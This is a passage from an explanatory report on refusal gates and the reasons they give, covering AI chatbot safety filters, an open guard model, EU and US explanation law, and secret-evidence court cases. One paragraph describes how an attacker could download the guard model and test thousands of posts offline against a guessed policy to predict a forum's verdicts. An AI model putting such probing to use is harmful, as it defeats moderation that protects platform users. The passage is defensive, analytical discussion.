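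For many users, getting an answer from another model matters more than knowing the reason. Developers can have the API automatically retry a refused request on a model that Anthropic recommends for that category, if there is one. The response names the model that answered and the category that caused the switch. In the Claude apps, a mistake by the filter can have lasting effects, because the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the filter may fire again if the original message is still in the conversation.

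### Charging for refusals

Anthropic charges for refusals in its biology, frontier-model development and reasoning-extraction categories even when Claude has produced no output. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they had low false-positive rates as of September 2026.

Charging for refused requests resembles the refundable deposit a shop could charge for repeated claims, except that the documentation doesn't mention refunds for users blocked by mistake. The charge also depends on the length of the request rather than the number of attempts. The refused request in Anthropic's example contains 412 tokens, the pieces of text by which it bills. At the same price per token, a developer whose agent sends a 100,000-token document pays about 240 times as much for one refusal. Honest users often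 need to send the whole document, so they can pay more per refusal than probers, who can keep their requests short. Still, a charge for each attempt discourages mass probing without withholding reasons from anyone.

### Full reasoning for developers only

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that anyone can download. A developer gives the model a written policy and some content, and the model returns both a judgement and the reasoning behind it to the developer. One suggested use is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

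The forum's developer can read all of that reasoning, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the download page for the larger version, describes the raw reasoning as intended for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. This is a recommendation, and once the forum has the model, it can show its users whatever it likes.

The download page doesn't explain the recommendation, but it makes sense because the reasoning is likely to repeat parts of the policy and may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. A forum could still use the reasoning to write a shorter message, such as "We blocked this post because it explains how to see through walls in ranked games." The author could then reply that the post describes a bug he had reported to the game's makers.

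Publishing the guard model also makes it more important for an operator to keep its policy secret. An attacker can download the model, write a guess at the forum's policy and test thousands of posts without the forum noticing. If the guess is close, the tests will predict many of the forum's verdicts.

Most filters don't produce reasons that a provider could give users. OpenAI says that traditional classifiers, including those behind the Moderation API it offers developers for checking content, are not given the written policy. They learn from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe by people. OpenAI has found that, with enough good examples, these classifiers can be more accurate than its reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard. They are also faster and need less computing power. In its own products, OpenAI often uses a small classifier to find content worth checking and a reasoning model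 to judge it.

The table compares what each recipient gets from the gates themselves.

| Item | Hidden filter at Fable 5's launch (user) | Claude API now (developer) | gpt-oss-safeguard (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | None | A refusal marker | A judgement under the developer's own policy |
| Score | None | None | None as standard |
| Category | None | One of five, or empty | Whatever the policy defines |
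| Matched text | None | None | No separate field, but the reasoning may mention it |
| Reasoning | None | One sentence, or empty | In full |
| Appeal route | None, since the user sees no refusal | Support or verification, in some categories | Whatever the developer provides |

The developer who uses gpt-oss-safeguard gets the most information, but she also operates that gate. A developer who uses the Claude API is closer to the refused customer, because Anthropic decides what the classifiers block. It would be fairer to compare that developer with the forum's users, who may receive only a verdict.

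### Where a complaint goes

If Fable 5's filters block a user, she can edit her message and try again, accept the other model's answer, or press "Send feedback" to report a mistake. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the filters, but its help pages contain no promise of a reply or a new verdict. If the refusal was for extracting reasoning and rewording doesn't help, a developer can contact support with the request number.

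Anthropic also relaxes some restrictions for people it has vetted. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one programme for defensive cybersecurity and another for organisations in the life sciences. These programmes offer recourse but no way to contest a past refusal. A hospital laboratory might find it worthwhile to apply, but a student with one harmless question probably wouldn't. The help pages list no equivalent programme for people who build AI models, whose complaints led to the June reversal.

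Providers publish few figures on how complaints are resolved. An outsider would need to know how many reports Anthropic received in each category, how many a person reviewed and how many led to a change to judge the feedback button. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it should be able to look up a disputed request if the user complains within that time.

The error rates also come from Anthropic, which runs the filters and now charges for refusals in the categories it considers most accurate. An outside auditor could check the rates by reading a random sample of refusals. If 5% of 400 refusals for frontier-model development turned out to have blocked harmless requests, the true share would probably be between 3% and 8%. The auditor and Anthropic would need to agree on what counts as harmless, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a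 safety margin.

The auditor would also have to decide which error rate to report. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 100 of a million harmless requests and correctly blocks 50 harmful ones. Its false positive rate is only 0.01%, but two-thirds of the requests it blocks are harmless. The second figure is the one that matters to a user who has just been charged for a refusal. Anthropic's pages refer to low "volumes" of false positives in one place and the lowest "rates" in another, but give no number for either.

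## Laws that require reasons for automated decisions

Anthropic does not promise to reply to users who report a blocked prompt. Laws in the European Union and the United States, however, give people who are refused a loan a right to the reasons. These laws cover only some operators and some decisions, and they differ in how much the operator must explain, from a short label to an account of how it used the person's data.

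### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An operator may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An operator relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

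If a person asks, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires an operator to tell her that it makes solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on her. The operator must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the operator to provide the same kind of information without being asked, when it tells people how it uses their data.

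People can easily lose this right when two companies share the work. SCHUFA, the German credit agency whose secret scoring method volunteers tried to reverse-engineer, sends scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

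In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an Article 22 decision if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. SCHUFA had claimed that only the lender made a decision. If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA had the information and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score had been calculated.

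The Court reached this result by testing three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

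A lender therefore can't remove the scoring company's duty by having employees sign off on each refusal if they nearly always follow the score. The judgment doesn't specify a percentage, though. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores would be close to the facts of OQ's case, but it's hard to say whether the ruling would cover a bank that refuses 60% of them after an employee has read the file.

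The ruling also affects whether an operator may use such a score. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's scoring law provided one, since that law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

The refund gate has a similar division of work, with The Retail Equation calculating the risk score and the shop sending the refusal. If a European shop almost always followed such a score, the scoring company could owe the customer an explanation. She would first have to show that losing the refund affected her significantly. That may be difficult if the refund was for a pair of headphones, but courts have applied these rules to small sums.

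### What the explanation must contain

One such case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The information the agency later gave CK, including a score, contradicted this by showing that she had very good credit. The agency also said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

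An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h), but the agency provided nothing more. A second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the agency owed CK. It appointed an expert, who said she should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the agency treated similar people alike, much as Le Merrer and Trédan would compare cases to expose a false reason.

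In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making worked and of its result. The operator must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The description must be concise, easy to understand and easy to obtain. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she probably couldn't follow either. The operator still has this duty even if its system is complicated.

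This requirement rules out both a bare verdict and full reasoning. "We cannot approve your application" doesn't explain any procedure or principles, and most people couldn't understand a printout of the model's weights. A reason specific to the case would often be about right.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the Court has moved towards what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The weaknesses Huang and Grote found in counterfactuals therefore now matter in law. For instance, a bank might comply by telling Aisha, their mortgage applicant, that she needed a higher income, when it had rejected her because a paid-off loan was still in its file.

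A different part of Article 15 would help her more. The Court pointed out that people have a separate right to see the personal data an operator holds about them, and that this is the right they should use to check whether the data are correct. Aisha should therefore ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation. With both, the old loan would be on the list, and she could see what the bank had done with it. A bank could save her the trouble by putting the two together:

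"Your monthly debt payments (2,500) were 50% of your monthly income (5,000). We refuse applications if payments are more than 40% of income."

This message seems to satisfy the judgment. It is short, names the data, states the rule the bank applied, and gives her what she needs to notice the mistake.

The words "actually applied" matter for gates that give false reasons. The Court said that if Dun & Bradstreet had used one method to assess CK and described another, it would have to explain the difference between the two results. An operator that invents an acceptable reason afterwards therefore breaks the law, even if the reason fits the verdict. But CK noticed the problem only because the explanation she received so obviously contradicted her refusal. The Court did not order the agency to give her other people's scores, so someone given a more plausible false explanation would still have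 trouble detecting it on their own.

It is also unclear how an operator should comply if its gate is a language model. The model's written reasoning may be unfaithful, so an operator that copies it into a letter can't be sure the letter describes the principles the model applied. The operator might be safer describing the data and instructions it gave the model, though a court could find that this leaves out too much.

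### Who weighs a claim of secrecy

The bank's message reveals its 40% limit, which the bank may regard as a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know and can't readily obtain, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

Austrian law used to deny people access, as a rule, if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this, because a country can't decide in advance how every conflict between access and secrecy should end. An operator that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It can order partial disclosure, but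 the person shouldn't be left with no information at all.

This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to give sensitive details to an intermediary. The operator can still claim secrecy, but it no longer decides whether the claim is justified.

In practice, the operator keeps its reasons secret until somebody challenges it, and a challenge can take years. The CJEU gave judgment in CK's case more than five years after the first Austrian court had ruled in her favour, and the case then went back to Vienna. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018 and got her judgment in December 2023. Few people would pursue a phone contract or a loan for that long, so most of the benefit goes to later applicants who can cite the rulings.

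Neither judgment deals with people gaming the rules. A shop that hides its refund limit from cheats would probably have to call the limit a trade secret, or rely on a national law that restricts access to protect the rights of others. The limit has commercial value because it is secret, but if a cheat can find it by making ten claims, a customer could argue that outsiders can readily obtain it, so the law doesn't protect it. An authority might also accept that the limit is a secret and still order the shop to tell the customer that it counted five returns.

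### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. This change would matter because the prohibition requires the operator to show that an exception applies.

Governments seem to have shared some of this concern. The Council of the EU's April note on the negotiations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but changes how to read the exception for contracts. At present, a refused applicant can argue that automation wasn't "necessary" for the contract because an employee could have made the decision. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would defeat this argument by letting an operator automate the decision even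 if a human could have made it, although the operator should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

The same draft would affect how people obtain reasons by counting a request for access as "excessive" if the operator can demonstrate an abusive intention. Operators can already refuse or charge for excessive requests. Examples of abusive intention include offering to drop a request in return for some benefit and making a request to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Refused applicants sometimes want their data because they are thinking of suing, so the effect on them would depend heavily on how courts read that phrase. Under the draft, repeated requests aren't automatically excessive.

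None of this is law yet. The governments announced their agreed position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed on their own position. Until the two sides agree on a text, the GDPR applies as the Court interpreted it in the cases of OQ and CK.

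### Decisions that a human makes with AI

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an employer's software ranks job applicants and a manager then considers each file properly, a rejected applicant probably can't use it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was meant to help in such cases.

The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. It applies if the deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

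Annex III includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits, but not refund gates, social media moderation or chatbot filters. Its credit category excludes software for detecting financial fraud. The annex also lists systems that help run critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. EU or national law can create further exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A borrower refused by a fully automated system would therefore rely on the GDPR.

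It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and that only particular duties and categories of system got more time. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027.

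Article 86 comes after the chapter that contains those rules, among the provisions on enforcement and remedies, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. But the provisions that define a high-risk system are in the earlier chapter. A bank could argue that none of its systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation before then. The bank's reading fits the purpose of the postponement better, though the literal reading better fits the order of the Act.

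If the first reading is right, an applicant might have a right to an explanation of a system before the employer has to tell her that it uses one. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, records that the political agreement of May 2026 set new dates for this duty too.

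### Removed posts and suspended accounts

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store users' content and include social media. A hosting service must give a user a statement of reasons if it restricts their content or account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The restriction can be removing a post, making it harder for others to find, suspending the account, or stopping payments.

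Because the duty to give reasons also covers demotions, it applies to some interventions that users would not otherwise notice. A platform that hides a European user's post for breaking its rules now normally has to tell the user.

The statement has to include the type and duration of the restriction, the facts the service relied on, and whether the service used automation to find the content or make the decision. It must also name the law or term the user broke, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. All this has to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so "You violated our community standards" would not be enough.

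The service is exempt from explaining its decision if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it removed deceptive commercial content that someone posted in bulk. Official orders to remove content have separate rules. The exception for bulk content prevents spammers from using the explanations to improve their next batch. But a small business wrongly taken for a spammer gets no explanation either, which is also a drawback of Stripe's generic decline for suspected fraud.

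Online platforms, except most small ones, must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision. They can't decide these complaints by automated means alone. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Platforms send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci audited 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted during its first 100 days. They found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's intended structure, and concluded that this structure didn't entirely suit what platforms had to report. Many entries were inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies.

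An audit like this can check whether platforms fill in the form properly, but not whether their reasons are right, because the database doesn't contain the posts. A researcher can count the removals labeled "hate speech" but can't tell whether the posts were hateful. Entries also consist largely of fixed categories, and a platform can attach the same sentence of explanation to millions of removals. Each statement might be formally complete without telling the user which part of her post was the problem. To measure that, researchers would need to collect from users both the messages they received and their posts.

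Article 4 of a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards business users has given businesses that sell through a platform an additional right to reasons for restrictions and suspensions. The Commission proposed to repeal the whole regulation, but Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the governments would repeal only parts of it. The April note from the Council of the EU lists the articles to keep indefinitely, and Article 4 isn't among them, so a suspended seller may eventually have to rely on the Digital Services Act alone.

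### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before anyone used machine learning to grant loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and applicants can recognise discrimination more easily if they know why they were refused. Regulation B sets out the detailed requirements.

The duty applies to a creditor that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan or closing an account. The creditor generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A creditor that has only a gate's verdict could say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score, but Regulation B expressly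 treats both reasons as insufficient.

The lender can still withhold a lot. According to the official commentary on the regulation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In Aisha's case, an American bank could give the reason category "excessive obligations in relation to income", which is on the regulation's sample form. She would learn that her debts were too high for her income, but not that the bank's limit was 40% or that it had calculated her figure as 50%.

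The American notice contains less than the European explanation, but people are more likely to get it, because the lender has to contact the applicant by a deadline, whereas a European borrower has to know that she can ask. Regulation B also doesn't distinguish between decisions by people and decisions by models, so American courts don't need to determine how closely a loan officer followed the score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so an American in OQ's position would at least know where to look for a mistake.

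The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by arguing that its model is too complicated to interpret. In 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of what she had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

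The circulars are guidance and don't bind the courts. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and said it would issue less guidance in future, so these two are weak evidence of how it would act today. But a lender that ignores them takes a risk, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation. An applicant can sue under the Act, whatever the Bureau decides to enforce.

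### State rules

Some states have tried to extend the duty beyond credit. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered high-risk systems used for decisions about jobs, housing, education, insurance and similar matters. As originally passed, it required an organisation that made an adverse decision to give its principal reasons, describe how the system contributed, and name the type and source of the data. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. But the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 under pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is a poor guide to what someone in Colorado can demand now.

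California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will then be able to ask a business to explain the technology's logic and the outcome in their case. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by giving an employee a real say in the decisions.

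California deals with gaming more directly than the GDPR does. A business can leave out trade secrets and information that would weaken its defences against fraud or security attacks. That would protect much of the information a fraud gate uses. The business initially decides for itself what to leave out, whereas under the CJEU's ruling an operator has to submit its claim of secrecy to an authority or a court.

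### Four refusals

How much a person can demand depends on what the gate blocked.

| What the gate did | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a loan | An explanation on request, if the decision was automated or closely followed an automated score | The principal reasons, normally within 30 days or on request |
| Suspended a social media account | A statement of reasons and a right to complain | No general federal duty |
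| Blocked a chatbot prompt | Probably no explanation, but access to stored personal data | No general federal duty |
| Blocked an action by the company's own AI agent | Nothing owed to the agent, but possibly something to a person affected | The same |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons when a platform suspends an account for what the user posted, but not when it does so over an unpaid bill. If the user earns a living through the account, an automated suspension could also be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which would let the user ask for an explanation of the logic as well as a statement of reasons.

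Of the four decisions, the blocked prompt is the one for which a legal duty to give reasons is least certain. It would be hard to argue that losing one answer from a chatbot affects someone as much as losing a loan. The Digital Services Act might apply instead, since a chatbot company stores what its users write. But lawmakers wrote its rules for services that host content, and it is unsettled how far a chatbot counts as one. Even if it does, the restrictions the Act lists are actions such as removal and suspension. Refusing to generate new text doesn't fit that list well, and switching the user to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, fits it even less.

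The user can still ask for a copy of her personal data. If the company has stored a record, linked to her account, that its filter flagged her prompt for cybersecurity, it probably has to include that record. She would then know the category, but not why the filter chose it. She would need to ask soon, because some companies delete this data after a few weeks. She would have a stronger legal case if the company closed her account after repeated blocks, because losing an account is more serious and closer to what both laws cover.

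In the last case, the agent has no rights under these laws, which protect people and, in some cases, businesses. If a company's gate stops its own agent from deleting a file, the company can tell the agent as much or as little as it likes. This changes if the blocked action would have benefited someone outside the company. Suppose an American bank's agent reviews an application and tries to approve the loan, but a gate blocks the approval because the applicant's debts are too high. The bank has refused her, so it must tell her the principal reasons. If the gate passed only "blocked" to the rest of the bank's systems and kept no record of the rule it applied, nobody at the bank could write an accurate notice.

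## What courts accept when reasons stay secret

Courts were ruling on withheld reasons long before anyone built a guard model. Governments have kept evidence from suspected terrorists, banks aren't allowed to tell customers that they have reported them to the authorities, and software companies have refused to reveal how they score people. Officials, not software, made the decision in some of these disputes, but the judges still had to decide what can stand in for a reason that the person isn't allowed to see. The designer of a gate has to decide the same thing.

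### A list that officials would neither confirm nor deny

The US No Fly List bars people from commercial flights to, from, within or over the country. A centre run by the FBI decides who goes on it, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers against it. The centre needs only "reasonable suspicion" that someone poses a threat, so it can list a person who probably doesn't pose one.

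Before 2015, a traveller whom an airline turned away could complain to a government redress programme. The programme eventually wrote to him that it had finished its review, but it didn't confirm whether he was on the no-fly list, explain why he might be, or tell him whether he could fly in future. If he went to court, the government gave its file to the judges but not to him.

Thirteen US citizens challenged this. One of them, the former Marine Ayman Latif, was stuck in Egypt and lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't fly home for a medical evaluation. Another, Raymond Knaeble, took 12 days to get home from Colombia by other routes and lost a job offer because he missed a medical examination.

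In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon ruled that the procedure violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the government. It applied the standard American test, which weighs the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error, including how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk. The court accepted that no government interest was more compelling than national security, but found that the plaintiffs had a great deal at stake and that the risk of error was high.

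The government argued that judges already protected travellers by reading the file. The Oregon court replied that the judge would be reading the same one-sided record the officials had used. If a man's file records a visit to a training camp during a week he spent in hospital, neither the official nor the judge will know the record is wrong unless somebody asks him.

The court also described the case of a woman named Ibrahim, whom the government put on the list in 2004 through human error. Officials soon took her off, but nobody discovered the error until 2013. In the meantime she lost her student visa, and when the government refused her a new one, somebody wrote "Terrorist" by hand on the letter.

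The court left it to the government to design a better procedure. It suggested giving people an unclassified summary of the reasons, or showing the secret reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance. It accepted that even these disclosures might sometimes be too dangerous, but the government would have to decide that case by case, and a court would have to be able to review each decision.

### A better procedure that the plaintiffs still lost under

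In 2015 the government began telling US citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list. A listed person can now ask for a second letter, which names the criterion he meets and may summarise the evidence. He can reply, and the head of the TSA then makes a final decision that he can challenge in court. The government also told several of the thirteen plaintiffs that they weren't on the list. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the plaintiffs, argues in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that the new process still denied them meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing.

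Four plaintiffs remained when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the new procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019). Three had received fairly detailed summaries that referred, for example, to statements they had allegedly made to the FBI about weapons training in Somalia. The fourth had received one sentence about the government's concerns over "the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. All four disputed the allegations.

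The court set a demanding standard. It held that listed people are normally entitled to all the reasons and to the evidence behind them. The government may withhold a reason only if two conditions hold:

1. The reason is classified and truly affects national security.
2. No reasonable substitute is possible, such as a summary or disclosure to a cleared lawyer.

The government must also tell the court what it is withholding, why, and why a less drastic measure wouldn't work.

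All four plaintiffs lost anyway. After reading the secret file, the judges decided that the government couldn't safely tell the fourth man anything more about Yemen. They found that the other three already knew most of the reasons, and that learning more wouldn't have helped them get off the list. The judges also refused a live hearing because cross-examining a witness might reveal a source, though they acknowledged that the decisions rested partly on disputed facts and hearsay.

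The finding that disclosure wouldn't have helped is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Latif*. A judge can assess how strong the file looks but can't know how someone would have answered an allegation he never saw.

### How much a single sentence can do

The Yemen letter comes close to giving a category of reason, and a similar statement has helped someone else challenge his listing successfully. The D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) mentions a man named Tarhuni, who learned only that the government had concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, based on information that included his reply.

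A short reason is useful if it directs a person to facts that he knows and the government doesn't, as "Your travel to Libya" does. But the government told a woman named Busic only that she "may be a threat to civil aviation or national security", which repeats the legal ground for the ban. She could do little except deny it. The D.C. Circuit (2023) nevertheless upheld the procedure she had gone through.

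Saad bin Khalid, whose case the same court decided in April 2026, received a partial explanation. The government cited his association with an unnamed terrorist organisation and his "candor" about his contacts in Pakistan during a 2012 interview, when he was a teenager. He suspected that the allegations came from his estranged mother but had no way to find out. The judges read the sealed file and ruled that the TSA had adequate grounds.

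The D.C. Circuit gave less weight to the harm than the courts in the west did, noting that Khalid could still travel by other means. It could also review only the TSA's decision to keep him on the list, not the FBI-run centre's decision to put him there. In a companion case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered his challenge to the wider terrorist watchlist, from which the No Fly List is drawn. A lower court had refused to hear that challenge because a win would automatically take him off the No Fly List, which only an appeals court can order. OQ risked a similar gap in legal protection between SCHUFA and her lender.

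People who are on the wider watchlist but can still fly learn much less. They receive what the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2023) calls a "cryptic statement" that the government has made any corrections it found necessary. They may face extra screening at airports, but so do many people who aren't on the list. A truck driver named Long said that the TSA had also denied him credentials relevant to his work because of the watchlist, and the Fourth Circuit (2025) allowed him to pursue his claim. Another plaintiff, Demir, has challenged what he calls the black-box redress process for people whom the government selects for extra screening. The ruling reproduced by FindLaw revived part of his case, but it did so by deciding which court should hear it.

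### The British rule on secret evidence

Britain's highest court at the time went further than the American courts. A 2005 law let the Home Secretary restrict terrorism suspects' liberty through "control orders", without a criminal conviction. The government could show a judge secret evidence in a hearing closed to the suspect and his own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represented the suspect's interests there.

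According to guidance in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, the advocate can ask for more documents, argue that the government should summarise some of the evidence for the suspect, and test the rest. But he can take instructions from the suspect only before seeing the secret evidence. After that, he needs the court's permission to communicate with the suspect.

Suppose an informant claims that the suspect met a bomb-maker in a café on 3 March. The advocate can ask whether the police paid the informant and whether the story has changed, but he can't ask the suspect where he was that day, even though the case may depend on the answer.

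A suspect known as AF was in this position. The trial judge found that the essence of the case against him was in the secret evidence and that he didn't know what it was, but thought that the special advocate gave him enough protection. Macdonald (2009), in *New Judgment*, reports that all nine judges in the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) held that a control order violates the right to a fair hearing if it rests solely or decisively on material that the suspect hasn't seen even in summary. According to the law report quoted in Inner Temple Library's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the suspect must know enough to give the special advocate effective instructions.

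In an earlier round of the litigation, one of the judges had suggested that secrecy might be acceptable if the court was quite sure that no challenge could have succeeded. The House of Lords abandoned that idea in AF's case. The Ninth Circuit used very similar reasoning ten years later, when it found that any failure to disclose more had done the plaintiffs no harm. If the British rule had applied to the man who went to Yemen, the government would probably have had to tell him more or take him off the list. But a ban on flying is less severe than a control order, so a British court might not have applied the rule as strictly.

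Lord Hoffmann had warned in the earlier round that such a rule would put the government in an impossible position, forcing it to reveal a secret or give up an order it considered necessary. Baroness Hale was less worried, observing that authorities in other countries often found they could disclose more than they had first thought when courts pushed them. In AF's case, the Home Secretary revoked the order rather than disclose more. If the suspicion was correct, the public lost some protection, and if it wasn't, AF had spent about three years under restrictions he couldn't effectively challenge.

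### What each substitute can catch

The three main substitutes for full disclosure find different mistakes, so they work better together.

| Substitute | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the person | Wrong facts about where she was, what she did or whom she met | Errors in anything that the summary leaves out |
| Security-cleared advocate | Unreliable sources, contradictions, and evidence that never needed to be secret | Anything that only the client could have explained |
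| Judge who reads the full file | A decision that the file doesn't support, or one based on improper grounds | Facts that never reached the file |

Khalid's case illustrates the last row. He feared that officials had listed him because he was a young Muslim man of Pakistani descent. The TSA's letter denied this, but he had no reason to trust a denial. The judges could check the sealed record and said it confirmed that the TSA had relied on permissible factors. A summary could not have shown him that, because the TSA would have written it.

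A cleared advocate costs more than a summary and isn't always available. In *Kashem*, the record didn't show that any plaintiff had a lawyer with the right clearance, so the court didn't need to decide whether the government should have used one.

### Reports that banks may not mention

An American bank that suspects money laundering must file a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in the transaction that the report exists, and they can face criminal penalties if they do. British law has a similar offence called tipping off. A launderer who learns of a report could move his money, destroy evidence or take revenge on the employee who filed it.

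These laws don't require a bank to close the account, but banks often close accounts they consider too risky. The American ban covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the transactions. A bank could therefore lawfully tell a customer that it was worried about his cash deposits, as long as this didn't reveal the report.

In practice, it is safer for a bank to give no customer a reason for closing an account. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts in a year and has filed reports on 300 of them. If it gave reasons to the other 700 customers, any customer who got no reason could guess that the bank had reported him. The bank therefore has to withhold reasons from all 1,000 to keep the 300 reports secret. The US government made much the same argument for its policy of neither confirming nor denying that a traveller was on the No Fly List, but it abandoned that policy for citizens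 after losing in court.

The customer can ask for his transaction records, complain, or try another bank. A lawsuit over the report itself is unlikely to succeed, because federal law protects banks from liability for filing such reports. He gets no summary and no special advocate, and usually no judge looks at the report. British customers can also complain about the bank for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can accept the bank's evidence in confidence and decide whether the closure was fair without showing the customer that evidence.

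Governments have recently become less willing to accept unexplained account closures. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British banks and payment firms generally have to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, except when they suspect serious crime or when explaining would be unlawful. This should help most customers, but it also lets them infer more when a bank gives no explanation, as in the example of the 1,000 accounts.

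In December 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported in preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted services to some lawful industries, such as firearms and oil and gas, or had required extra approval to serve them. The banks had written policies for this, so their reasons had nothing to do with confidential reports. A customer who hears only that the bank has closed his account can't tell whether the reason was such a policy or a confidential report.

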